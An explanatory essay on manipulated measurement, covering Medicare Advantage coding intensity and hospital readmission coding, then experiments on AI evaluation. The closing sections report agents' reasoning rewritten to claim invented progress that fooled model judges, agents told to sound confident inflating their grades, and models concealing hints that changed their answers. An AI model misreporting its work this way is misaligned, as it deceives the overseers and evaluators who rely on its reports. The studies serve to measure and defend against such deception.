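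MedPAC estimates overall coding intensity at about 14 percent for 2024. Eight MA organisations averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below Medicare's standard 5.9 percent deduction, so those plans lost more to the deduction than they gained from coding. Johnson found that only 43 diagnosis codes accounted for three-quarters of the difference in coding rates for the 10 conditions that contributed most to the gap under the payment formula used before 2024.

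### Why estimates of 2 and 10 percent can both be right

In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues, all Medicare officials, published a much smaller estimate. They found that coding added only an estimated 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the standard deduction. Two months later, on the day of MedPAC's annual report, the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance issued a memo titled *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026). The memo compared this estimate with MedPAC's earlier 10 percent and argued that the lower figure cast serious doubt on the commission's methods. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board drew a similar conclusion.

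The two numbers describe different payment formulas. MedPAC's 10 percent is its estimate for 2022 and 2023, when Medicare used the old formula. The officials used 2022 data to calculate what the scores would have been under the new formula, which Medicare phased in from 2024. The new formula drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that it roughly halved the coding difference in this calculation, and that the deduction then removed most of what was left. According to Arnold Ventures, when the officials applied MedPAC's method to the old formula, they found the same difference for 2022 as MedPAC had.

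To make the main estimates comparable, the table shows each one before and after the 5.9 percent deduction. Where a source gives only one of these figures, we calculated the other from it.

| Estimate | Payment formula | Before the deduction | After the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC, 2023 payments | Old | about 17% | about 10% |
| MedPAC, 2024 payments | Two-thirds old, one-third new | about 14% | about 8% |
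| Medicare officials, 2022 data recalculated | New | about 8% | 1.5 to 2% |
| Johnson, 2024 scores recalculated | New | 9% | about 3% |
| MedPAC, 2026 projection | New | about 10% | about 4% |

Under the new formula, the estimates range from about 2 to 4 percent after the deduction, with higher figures for later years. Some of that increase may arise because MedPAC's projection includes patients with kidney failure, whom Johnson left out. Insurers may also have found other diagnoses to record. The officials' calculation did not account for this because it assumed that insurers would code the same way under either formula. Adler and colleagues conclude that the calculation probably overstates how much the new formula will reduce coding intensity.

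Michael Chernew, who chairs MedPAC, and colleagues also compared the two sets of estimates in a *Health Affairs Forefront* article. On the podcast Health Affairs This Week (2026), Benedic Ippolito, one of the three economists who wrote the commentary on the officials' paper, said the article found the officials' results largely consistent with MedPAC's. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, though Chernew has an obvious interest in it.

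Some insurers also object that MedPAC generalises to all MA members from people who switched out of traditional Medicare, Healthcare Dive reports. MedPAC uses these switchers to estimate favourable selection, the tendency of MA to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict even when coding is the same. It estimates coding intensity from the national averages described above. MedPAC expects MA payments to exceed the cost of traditional Medicare by $76 billion in 2026, and attributes $57 billion of this to selection and $22 billion to coding. A flaw in the switcher method could therefore change the total a great deal without changing the coding estimate.

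The law requires Medicare to deduct at least 5.9 percent and lets it deduct more if coding differences justify it. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, treats Medicare's decision to keep the minimum for 2026 as a rejection of MedPAC's estimates. The decision is weak evidence about the amount of extra coding, because Medicare has never gone above the minimum, whatever the estimates showed.

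MedPAC has used insurers' bids to test whether its overall total is plausible. If selection and coding had no effect, the 2026 bids would imply that private plans spend 28 percent less on medical care than traditional Medicare would for the same people. With MedPAC's adjustments, the saving is 18 percent. Three recent studies found savings of 12 to 16 percent, much closer to the adjusted figure. The test supports a large combined effect of selection and coding but provides little evidence of how much comes from each.

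### Are the extra diagnoses accurate?

Insurers have a reasonable explanation for recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022) argues that private plans need full information about members' illnesses to coordinate care and treat problems early, while traditional Medicare pays for each service. For example, a plan can't enrol someone in a diabetes program if it doesn't know they have diabetes. On this view, traditional Medicare's records are incomplete, and part of what researchers call coding intensity reflects diagnoses missing from those records.

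The estimates above don't rule this out, because they all measure the difference between two ways of keeping records. Geruso and Layton considered a complete list of illnesses as an alternative standard and rejected it. Such a list would be hard to define, since a patient's blood sugar can cross the threshold for diabetes several times in a year. Using it as the standard would also leave out the cost of compiling it. If a contractor charges $1.00 to find a code that brings in $1.50, the insurer gains even if knowing about the diagnosis is worth only 20 cents to the patient.

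If plans record diagnoses to manage care, those that record the most should treat the recorded conditions at least as often as other plans do. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang et al., 2026) examined this with a 20 percent sample of MA claims from 2019. The study ranked contracts in the same area by how often they recorded diagnoses for people who had switched from traditional Medicare, after adjusting for differences between those people. HMO contracts tended to rank higher, as in the county study. Members of high-ranking contracts were less likely to receive the procedures and prescriptions that normally go with their diagnoses.

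That result counts against the care-management explanation, at least for the heaviest coders. The diagnoses could still be true, because a plan that searches thoroughly will find more mild cases, which often need no treatment. HMOs may also restrict some treatments that other plans allow. The care-management explanation fits chart reviews less well than home visits, because a diagnosis sent only to Medicare cannot change what the patient's doctor does.

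Claims can show even less about intent. A claim contains a code, a date and the provider's name, and a chart review record may contain little more than the code. If an insurer's records list major depression for 2,000 members who take no antidepressants, doctors may have recorded old episodes as current, busy staff may have accepted a code that software suggested, or patients may have been in therapy outside the plan. A manager may also have told staff to add a diagnosis that they knew was wrong. All of these would raise the risk score by the same amount. Auditors find unsupported diagnoses, but, as with the stroke codes, those alone do not prove intent. An investigator would also need other evidence, such as coders' instructions and bonus terms, and what managers did after someone told them that a code was wrong.

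## Hospitals: studies of severity coding and relabelled admissions

Hospitals, like insurers, record the diagnoses that determine their pay, but researchers can study hospitals' coding more directly than insurers' coding because Medicare has changed its hospital prices and claim forms on known dates. Patients' health changes little from one month to the next, so a sudden jump in recorded illness on one of those dates almost certainly comes from the way hospitals fill in their claims.

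### What hospitals did when complications paid more

Many of Medicare's diagnosis-related groups came in pairs, and until 1988 a hospital received the higher price if the patient had complications or was above a certain age. Medicare then learned that patients without complications cost about the same to treat whatever their age, so it dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. According to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, prices rose by an average of 11 percent for the groups with complications and fell by an average of 6 percent for the others. If Medicare had paid $5,000 and $4,000 for a pair before the change, it would pay $5,550 and $3,760 afterward. The extra payment for recording a complication would rise from $1,000 to $1,790.

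The reform changed the prices for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005) used it as a natural experiment, with claims from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals responded mainly by coding patients into the diagnosis groups whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. According to the NBER summary, the extra payments came to $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals tried to attract more patients with the newly profitable diagnoses, or gave those patients more or better care.

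These findings fit the inflation model described earlier. Dafny concludes that hospitals mostly do not change treatment or admissions in response to the price of a particular diagnosis, but do use sophisticated coding strategies.

Some of the extra complications hospitals recorded were probably real. Under the old rule, a hospital got the higher price for any older patient, so it had no financial reason to record that patient's complications. Once the age rule ended, recording them could raise the price, so even an honest hospital would have started doing it.

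Hospitals had a similar choice with pneumonia, because they could bill some lung infections either as simple pneumonia or as a more serious respiratory infection that paid more. Silverman and Skinner reported in 2004 that the share of these patients in the best-paid group rose between 1989 and 1996 by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Even if for-profit hospitals treat different patients, it is hard to see why a hospital's patients would become so much sicker just as its owners changed.

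Crespin and colleagues reported a more recent increase in *Health Affairs* in 2024. In five states, the number of discharges in the highest-severity groups grew by 41 percent between 2011 and 2019. The researchers expected growth of 13 percent, based on changes in patients, lengths of stay and hospitals. Upcoding may explain up to two-thirds of the growth. The true share could be lower, because their method counts any worsening of patients' health that the data did not capture as upcoding.

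### How recorded severity lowers a readmission rate

The readmission penalty gave hospitals a further reason to record more illness. Congress created the program in March 2010, and Medicare imposed the first penalties in October 2012. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) explains that the first year's penalties depended on readmissions between July 2008 and June 2011, so hospitals had reason to respond as soon as the law passed. The commission calculated that one excess readmission for heart failure cost a penalised hospital almost five times as much as the original stay.

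Readmissions then fell. Across all conditions, the share of patients who had an unplanned readmission within 30 days dropped from 16.7 percent in 2010 to 15.6 percent in 2016, according to MedPAC, which had first published a 2016 figure of 15.0 percent and later corrected it. These are raw rates, which take no account of how ill the patients were. Most studies of the program use adjusted rates, which they calculate roughly as follows:

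adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (actual rate ÷ rate predicted from patients' recorded illnesses)

Suppose the long-run average, the actual rate and the predicted rate are all 20 percent. If hospitals list more illnesses and the predicted rate rises to 22 percent, the adjusted rate falls to 18.2 percent, even though the same number of patients came back.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014 at 3,259 hospitals that faced the penalty and 1,115 that did not. They attributed 63 percent of the fall in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at the hospitals that faced the penalty and by 20 percent at the others.

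That difference looks like a response to the penalty, but the researchers avoided calling it one. One of them, Andrew Ryan, said hospitals might have recorded too little before the program began, rather than too much afterwards.

### A longer claim form

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane explanation in a change to the electronic claim format. Until the end of 2010, most hospitals used a format with room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth for the external cause of an injury. In January 2011, most switched to one with room for 25.

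In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most the old format allowed. Two months later, only 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed 11 or more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed. This suggests that hospitals already had more diagnoses to report for their sickest patients but had run out of space. If they had suddenly begun to search harder for illnesses, some of the shorter lists should have grown too.

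Ody and colleagues measured the effect on readmission rates by calculating each patient's risk twice, once from all the diagnoses and once from only the first nine on each claim. They studied heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, the three conditions the penalty covered at first. Before the law passed, the adjusted readmission rate was falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Between the law and the first penalties, it fell by 1.22 points a year when adjusted for all diagnoses, but by only 0.71 when adjusted for the first nine. The longer claim form accounted for 48 percent of the apparent acceleration.

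The change of form can also explain why recorded illness rose faster at the hospitals that faced the penalty. The comparison group was critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and their patients had fewer recorded diagnoses to begin with. A patient with 14 illnesses would have nine recorded on the old form and all 14 on the new one, while a patient with seven would have seven recorded on both. Hospitals with sicker patients would therefore report a larger increase even if no hospital was trying to avoid a penalty.

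Ody and colleagues add that this part of the penalty is hard to manipulate. The formula relies mainly on diagnoses from the year before the stay and ignores many that a hospital records only during the stay. To manipulate it, a hospital would have to code a patient's earlier care more heavily, before knowing whether that patient would be admitted for one of the three conditions.

Even with only nine diagnoses per claim, readmissions for these conditions fell by 1.35 percentage points more over 30 months than the earlier trend implied. They also fell faster than readmissions for other conditions, which earlier studies had taken as evidence that the penalty worked. But the penalised conditions started from higher rates. If readmissions fall by a tenth everywhere, a rate of 24 percent drops by 2.4 points and a rate of 16 percent by only 1.6. When the economists compared percentage changes instead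 of points, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions across all hospitals and conditions by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

The longer form probably distorted judgements about the program more than it distorted the penalties. Medicare compares each hospital with others over the same years, so extra diagnoses recorded at every hospital largely cancel out. Some distortion remains because hospitals with the sickest patients had the most diagnoses to add.

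### How much of the added severity was real

*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) used data on 48 million discharges from 2,850 hospitals to examine what happened when the form changed on 1 January 2011. The average number of illness categories per patient jumped by 18 percent that day. The jump was almost the same for the penalised conditions as for the rest, and patients' average age did not jump.

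The researchers then tested whether the longer lists helped to predict readmissions. They took pairs of patients, only one of whom later returned to hospital, and measured how often a statistical model gave that patient the higher risk, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. Adding the recorded illnesses to the model improved its score by 3.8 percentage points before 2011 and by 4.7 afterwards. Sukul and colleagues call this a minimal gain and conclude that hospitals' coding had changed more than their patients had. Even a small gain suggests that some of the extra diagnoses were informative.

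The same study contains some signs of intent. From 2011 the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records, which can make coding easier. After a hospital qualified for these payments, the number of illness categories recorded per patient rose by about 0.2 for the penalised conditions and fell very slightly for the others. Better record-keeping alone should have affected both. On the other hand, the weights that determine payment for a stay fell for the penalised conditions, which does not fit a general effort to bill for sicker patients. Large hospitals added more categories than small ones when the form changed, but they may have had more staff to do the coding, or sicker patients.

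MedPAC believes that part of the increase in severity was real. Between 2010 and 2016, admissions per person in traditional Medicare fell by 17 percent. If hospitals stopped admitting the mildest cases, the patients they still admitted would have been sicker on average. MedPAC supports this with evidence that does not depend on how many illnesses a hospital lists, such as where heart failure patients went after leaving the hospital. The share who went home without needing further care at home fell from 49.1 percent in 2010 to 45.1 percent in 2017, and the share who went to a hospice grew.

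The commission also used heart attacks as a check. Hospitals have little discretion over whether to admit these patients, so the mix of patients should have changed less than for other conditions. Between 2010 and 2016, the raw rate fell from 19.0 to 15.9 percent and the adjusted rate from 19.2 to 15.8. If heavier coding had caused the decline, the adjusted rate should have fallen well below the raw one. MedPAC takes the small gap between them as evidence that the higher severity recorded for heart failure and pneumonia was at least partly genuine.

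The raw rate is calculated without secondary diagnoses, so they cannot explain a fall in it. But it still depends on which hospital stays Medicare counts.

### Patients who came back but were not counted

Medicare does not count a returning patient as a readmission if the hospital keeps them under observation. It also does not count an observation stay as a first stay, so if a hospital sends someone home after observation and admits them a week later, that admission does not count as a readmission either.

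In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations*, Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021) used all traditional Medicare claims from 2014 to count the returns to hospital that the program leaves out because one or both stays were classed as observation. For heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), these made up 155,553 of 876,033 returns, or 18 percent. In about half of them, the hospital had admitted the patient the first time and used observation for the return. In another third the order was reversed, and in the rest both stays were observation.

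Observation was becoming more common. If the measure had missed the same 18 percent every year, it would still have tracked improvement fairly well. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on the trend with 8.9 million hospitalisations, comparing the 15 months before the law passed with October 2012 to the end of 2015. The study used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the longer form does not affect its results.

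| Stays counted | Conditions | Return rate before the law | Return rate under penalties | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | Penalised | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Admissions only | Other | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Admissions and observation | Penalised | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Admissions and observation | Other | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

When only admissions were counted, the penalised conditions improved by 0.35 points more than the others. Counting observation stays as well shrank the fall for penalised conditions by more than half, and they no longer improved more than the others.

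Observation stays had a large effect on the fall in readmissions, even though they made up only 4.4 percent of stays for the penalised conditions by the later period, because the fall was also small. For every 100 patients whose first stay was an admission, about 1.5 fewer were readmitted, but only about 0.7 fewer returned for either an admission or an observation stay. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to an increase in patients who returned and stayed under observation.

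The case that the penalty had no effect is weaker than the case that the measure overstated the decline. When Sabbatini and colleagues looked only at patients whose first stay was an admission, and counted returns for either admission or observation, return rates for penalised conditions still improved by 0.31 points more than those for other conditions. The gap was similar among patients whose first stay was observation, though not statistically significant. It disappears when the two groups are combined because observation grew from 14 to 21 percent of all stays for the other conditions. Patients under observation return less often, so their growing share lowered the average return rate for those conditions.

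Which figure is better depends on where the extra observation patients came from. If hospitals would previously have admitted them, the combined figure is the right one, because it covers the same kinds of patients throughout. If emergency departments would previously have sent some of them home, the combined figure overstates the improvement in the other conditions and could hide a small benefit of the penalty.

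Another comparison in the study is less favourable to the program. Readmissions for the penalised conditions fell by about half a percentage point more at exempt hospitals than at hospitals subject to the penalty, whether or not the researchers counted observation stays.

MedPAC reached a more favourable conclusion from similar facts. It found that adjusted readmission rates for five penalised conditions fell by 2.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016, or by 1.7 points when observation stays were included. MedPAC describes this offset as small, although it is more than a third of the decline overall and half of it for heart attacks. It also acknowledges that fuller coding affected its adjusted rates. When emergency department visits are counted as well, the share of patients who returned for some kind of hospital care rose by 0.3 points. Emergency visits were also rising among people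 who had not recently been in hospital, so the penalty was probably not the main reason for this increase.

### Did hospitals relabel patients to avoid the penalty?

If hospitals were using observation stays to avoid penalties, these stays should have grown faster for the penalised conditions than for others. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 7.2 million hospitalisations. It compared the penalised conditions with others that hospitals had also treated mostly through admission, because patients with chest pain or dizziness were always much more likely to be kept for observation than patients with heart failure.

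For the three original conditions, observation rose from 2.2 percent of stays before the law to 4.0 percent in the first two years of penalties, and for the comparison group it rose from 4.2 to 5.8 percent. Under the penalties, growth was faster for the penalised conditions by only 0.02 percentage points a month, a statistically significant difference that adds up to about half a point over two years. The researchers also found no sign that hospitals penalised in the first year behaved differently from the others.

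The results for COPD, which Medicare added to the program later, are less clear. Observation stays rose from 8.4 to 11.9 percent of COPD stays and from 5.3 to 6.6 percent of stays in the comparison group. The difference in monthly growth between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate response.

Other comparisons support the main result. MedPAC reported that between 2011 and 2013, observation stays of at least 24 hours grew by 22.2 percent among people who had left hospital within the previous 30 days, and by 22.1 percent in the Medicare population as a whole, where most patients could not have counted as readmissions. Hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have larger increases in observation, but the correlation was weak, at −0.11.

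The 30-day limit allows a sharper test of whether hospitals prolong observation to avoid admitting patients. Admitting a returning heart failure patient adds to a hospital's readmissions on day 30 after discharge but not on day 31, so if hospitals were doing this, observation stays should become shorter as soon as the limit passes. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, looked for such a change in 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals and found none overall. At hospitals that had avoided penalties, stays were about an hour longer just before the limit than just after it. These hospitals may have avoided penalties partly by using observation, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used other models or only the days closest to the limit.

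Wright and colleagues also argue that relabelling would have cost hospitals more than it saved. Medicare may pay over 75 percent less for an observation stay than for an admission, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000 per hospital, or 0.64 percent of its Medicare patient revenue. But in some cases the incentive to relabel is much stronger than these averages suggest. If a heart failure admission pays $8,000, putting a returning patient under observation might cost the hospital $6,000, whereas one excess readmission could add almost $40,000 to its penalty, by MedPAC's estimate.

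A hospital that expected a penalty could therefore have gained a good deal by relabelling returning patients, but the studies suggest that few did so on a large scale. This may be because the penalty comes later and depends on three years of data and on other hospitals' results, so a doctor deciding whether to admit someone could hardly know how much the decision would affect it.

### How billing rules changed what the measure counted

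Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) responded to the study by Wright and colleagues in a commentary, *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*. They argue that hospitals mostly used observation as Medicare's rules required. Medicare generally expects a hospital to admit a patient only if the patient is likely to need care lasting at least two midnights. As hospitals became more efficient, more stays were shorter than that. Medicare also removed some procedures from the list of those it would pay for only as inpatient care, and its contractors refused to pay for short admissions they judged unnecessary. These changes applied to patients with all sorts of conditions, so they can explain why observation grew at a similar rate inside and outside the penalty program.

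The evidence for any one of these causes is weaker than the evidence against deliberate avoidance. Observation was already growing in 2008, before the contractors' audits expanded nationwide. Wright and colleagues found no change in the trend around October 2013, when the two-midnight rule took effect. Better outpatient treatment may also have let doctors avoid admitting some patients.

Whatever the mix of causes, the readmission rate became less accurate, and it would have done so even if hospitals had faced no penalty and had not manipulated it, because other rules changed what counted as a readmission. The economic models described earlier predict a different kind of distortion, which arises when a party gains from a favourable report. A heavier fine for misreporting would not have helped, since most of the bills were probably correct.

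A change in the coding of lung disease shows how much a rule alone can affect hospitals' results. Under new coding guidance in late 2016, hospitals were to list COPD as the main diagnosis for patients who had both a COPD flare-up and a lung infection such as pneumonia. Previously, they had listed whichever condition was chiefly responsible for the admission. MedPAC found that within a year, COPD admissions rose by 71,000 and pneumonia admissions fell by 50,000. Death rates appeared to rise for both conditions.

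According to MedPAC, the patients who moved were probably at lower risk than most pneumonia patients but higher risk than most COPD patients. Taking them out of the pneumonia group raised its average death rate, and adding them to the COPD group raised that average too. But when the commission combined the two conditions, the death rate fell from 14.0 to 13.9 percent. The guidance changed back at the end of 2017.

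Rule changes can also affect which hospitals pay penalties, because hospitals differ in how often they use observation. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients after an admission, and 200 return to each. One keeps 10 of the 200 under observation and admits the rest, for a readmission rate of 19 percent. The other keeps 50 under observation and admits the rest, for a rate of 15 percent. If their patients are equally ill, the first hospital is more likely to face a penalty, even though the same number of patients returned to each.

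Counting days under observation would remove this difference, but Sheehy and colleagues expect hospitals to object if Medicare treats observation as an admission for the penalty and as cheaper outpatient care for payment. Other gaps would also remain. For example, a growing number of patients have operations at independent surgery centres. If a hospital then admits one of them for a complication, the penalty program does not count this as a readmission, because the operation did not take place during a hospital admission.

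## Experiments on model-written reasoning as evidence

Researchers who study AI evaluations can change one input, keep everything else fixed and measure the effect on the score, whereas economists who study hospitals had to wait for Medicare to change a price or a claim form. The AI researchers have tested the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works, in two main ways. Some rewrote it to see whether a model judge's grade would change. Others changed the question given to a model to see whether the chain of thought would include any mention of the change.

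### Why evaluators read the reasoning

An agent's actions can be ambiguous. A coding agent that deletes a test file may be removing a duplicate or getting rid of a test that its code fails, and the command is the same either way. The reasoning just before the command may show why the agent deleted the file.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, gives some evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps in judging its work. In OpenAI's tests, one model read a record of another's work and answered a question about it, such as whether the other model had cheated on a coding task. It did substantially better when the record included the reasoning than when it showed only actions and final answers. OpenAI has also said that its monitoring of reasoning, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face,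 an AI company.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model through its written reasoning. The model must write its reasoning down, and must need to do so for complex tasks. People must be able to read the reasoning, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor, whether a person or a model, must be able to spot harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and must do better with it than with the actions alone. An evaluator who grades an agent's work also needs the reasoning to be accurate about the outside world.

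### Rewriting the reasoning and leaving the actions alone

*Gaming the Judge*, from January 2026, tested what happens when the reasoning is wrong about the outside world. The researchers took 800 logs of agents doing web tasks such as shopping and booking travel. Each step in a log had a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and an action. A language model rewrote only the reasoning. Nine models acted as judges and graded each log as a success or a failure. Rewriting the reasoning could not change whether the agent had completed its task, so a reliable judge should have given the same grade before and after.

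The study uses two main measures:

false positive rate = failed runs marked as successes ÷ all failed runs

judgment flip rate = failed runs whose mark changes from failure to success ÷ failed runs first marked as failures

The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. With the original reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked 105 of these as successes, a false positive rate of 29 percent. When the reasoning was rewritten to describe progress that had never happened, the rate rose to about 56 percent, or 203 runs. GPT-4o changed its verdict to success on 42 percent of the 255 failures it had originally marked correctly, or about 107 runs. The total rose by only 98 because it also changed a few verdicts from success to failure.

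The abstract reports that false positive rates rose by up to 90 percent. This is a relative increase, and it closely fits GPT-4o, whose rate nearly doubled. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had a larger relative increase of 117 percent, but its rate only rose from 6 to 14 percent.

Some rewrites changed only the style. Making the agent sound more confident, without adding any facts, raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points, while making it sound more careful and methodical had a smaller effect. Other rewrites changed the content by adding progress that had not happened, website faults that did not exist, or a redefinition of the task that made the agent's work seem sufficient. Invented progress had the largest effect on average. It raised the rates for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small Chinese model, by 20 to 30 points, and pushed those for GLM-4.1V and the larger Qwen-2.5 above 50 percent.

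In one task, an agent had to find a hotel package in Japan starting on 30 March, but it clicked on 31 March. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the run as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a false claim that it had selected the right date, Gemini marked the run as a success, although the log still contained the click on 31 March.

Difficulty reading images explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. A judge's accuracy on the original logs was also a poor guide to its resistance to invented progress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on those logs by a common combined measure, but invented progress raised Claude's false positive rate by only 7.5 points.

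The labels used to calculate these rates are imperfect. Benchmark annotations provided the labels for 300 runs, and GPT-5, whose labels had matched one person's on a set of 50 tasks, provided them for the other 500. GPT-5-mini had one of the lowest false positive rates among the judges, at 8 percent on the original logs, but some of that advantage may come from making the same mistakes as GPT-5, which belongs to the same model family.

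### Warning the judge

The simplest remedy was to tell the judge to base its decision on actions and screenshots and not to accept the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows the effect on four judges.

| Judge | Real successes recognised, original logs | False positive rate, original logs | Increase with invented progress | Increase with invented progress and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
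| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning more than halved the increase for the two most resistant judges but did little for Pixtral, a small model from Mistral. Asking the judge to list the task's requirements and then check each one helped less consistently. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade each run many times and took the majority verdict. Using 32 votes instead of 4 took eight times the computation but reduced the relative increase in its false positive rate only from about 93 to 84 percent.

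The stricter judges also rejected more good work. Across judges, strong warnings or removing the reasoning reduced flip rates by as much as 30 to 40 percent, but the share of real successes they recognized fell by 10 to 20 points. With 440 successes in this set, 44 to 88 more runs would be wrongly marked as failures, while cutting GPT-4o's increase from 27 to 18 points avoids about 32 false passes. That trade may be worthwhile for an evaluator deciding whether an agent is safe to release, but it makes less sense for a company that only wants to know which of two agents books more hotels.

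Removing the reasoning leaves nothing to manipulate, but o4-mini then recognised only about 67 percent of successes, down from 80. Making up for this would take a large gain in precision, the share of "success" verdicts that are correct, but precision barely improved across the judges. The reasoning evidently helps judges understand what an agent's clicks were for. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the remedies mostly make judges stricter, not much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

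This fits Frankel and Kartik's result that manipulable data usually deserve less weight, but not zero. For example, a judge could use the reasoning to find the relevant screenshot, then decide from the screenshot whether the agent had selected the right date. The researchers recommend a similar approach, in which a judge checks each claim in the reasoning against the visible evidence, but they did not train or test a judge built specifically for this.

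### Would agents write such text themselves?

In the main experiment, the misleading text came from the researchers, not the agents. The results therefore show how much invented progress could raise an agent's grade, but not how often agents invent it. If a tenth of failed runs contained invented progress and the rest were unaltered, GPT-4o's false positive rate would rise by about 2.7 percentage points instead of 27.

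A smaller experiment in the same paper is a little closer to natural behaviour. Two agents built on the same model each attempted 50 web tasks. One had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other had instructions to sound confident and treat problems as minor. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but the success rate that GPT-4o assigned to the confident agent was 22.9 percentage points above the true rate, and the rate that GLM-4.1V assigned was 19.6 points above it.

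These agents wrote their own reasoning, but they sounded confident only because they were told to. The confident tone can't explain the whole excess, since both judges pass about 30 percent of failed runs even when nobody has altered the reasoning. An instruction to sound confident might also affect what an agent does, not just what it writes, so the main experiment rewrote logs after the agents had finished.

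All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the more capable ones were generally harder to mislead, so current models may do better. The results also may not carry over to coding agents. A coding agent can edit the files that a judge would use to check its claims, whereas a web agent cannot alter the pages it visits, so a coding agent's false reports may be harder to detect.

### Testing whether models disclose a hint

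*Gaming the Judge* examined whether the reasoning matched the websites, while a second group of experiments tests whether it matches the cause of the model's answer. Researchers can't observe that cause directly, so they create one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint or presents C as the result of working through the problem.

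Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test whether models disclose the hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewarded models for answers they could reach by exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases. The training rewarded only the answers, so the models received no reward for disclosing how they had reached them.

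Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning disclosed the hint in 70 percent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have consistently higher disclosure rates, and two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56 and 81 percent.

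DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the model version may have changed. The two studies may also have counted different things as disclosure. Young's data show how much this can matter, because he scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, such as a reference to the professor, and three other models voted on cases where it found none.

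| Kind of hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key | 79% | 88% |

Hints from a professor rank second to last for disclosure on Claude's scores and first under the keyword method. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, then argues for the same answer on other grounds, would count as disclosure under the keyword method but not necessarily under Claude's. The choice of method also changes how models rank, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the 12 on Claude's scores and first under the keyword method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues from such differences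 that a single disclosure rate is not an objective property of a model.

An evaluator who reads only a model's final answers would miss much more than one who also reads its reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 88 percent of cases and in the final answer in about 29 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but an answer that gives only a letter and a short explanation would also leave out the hint.

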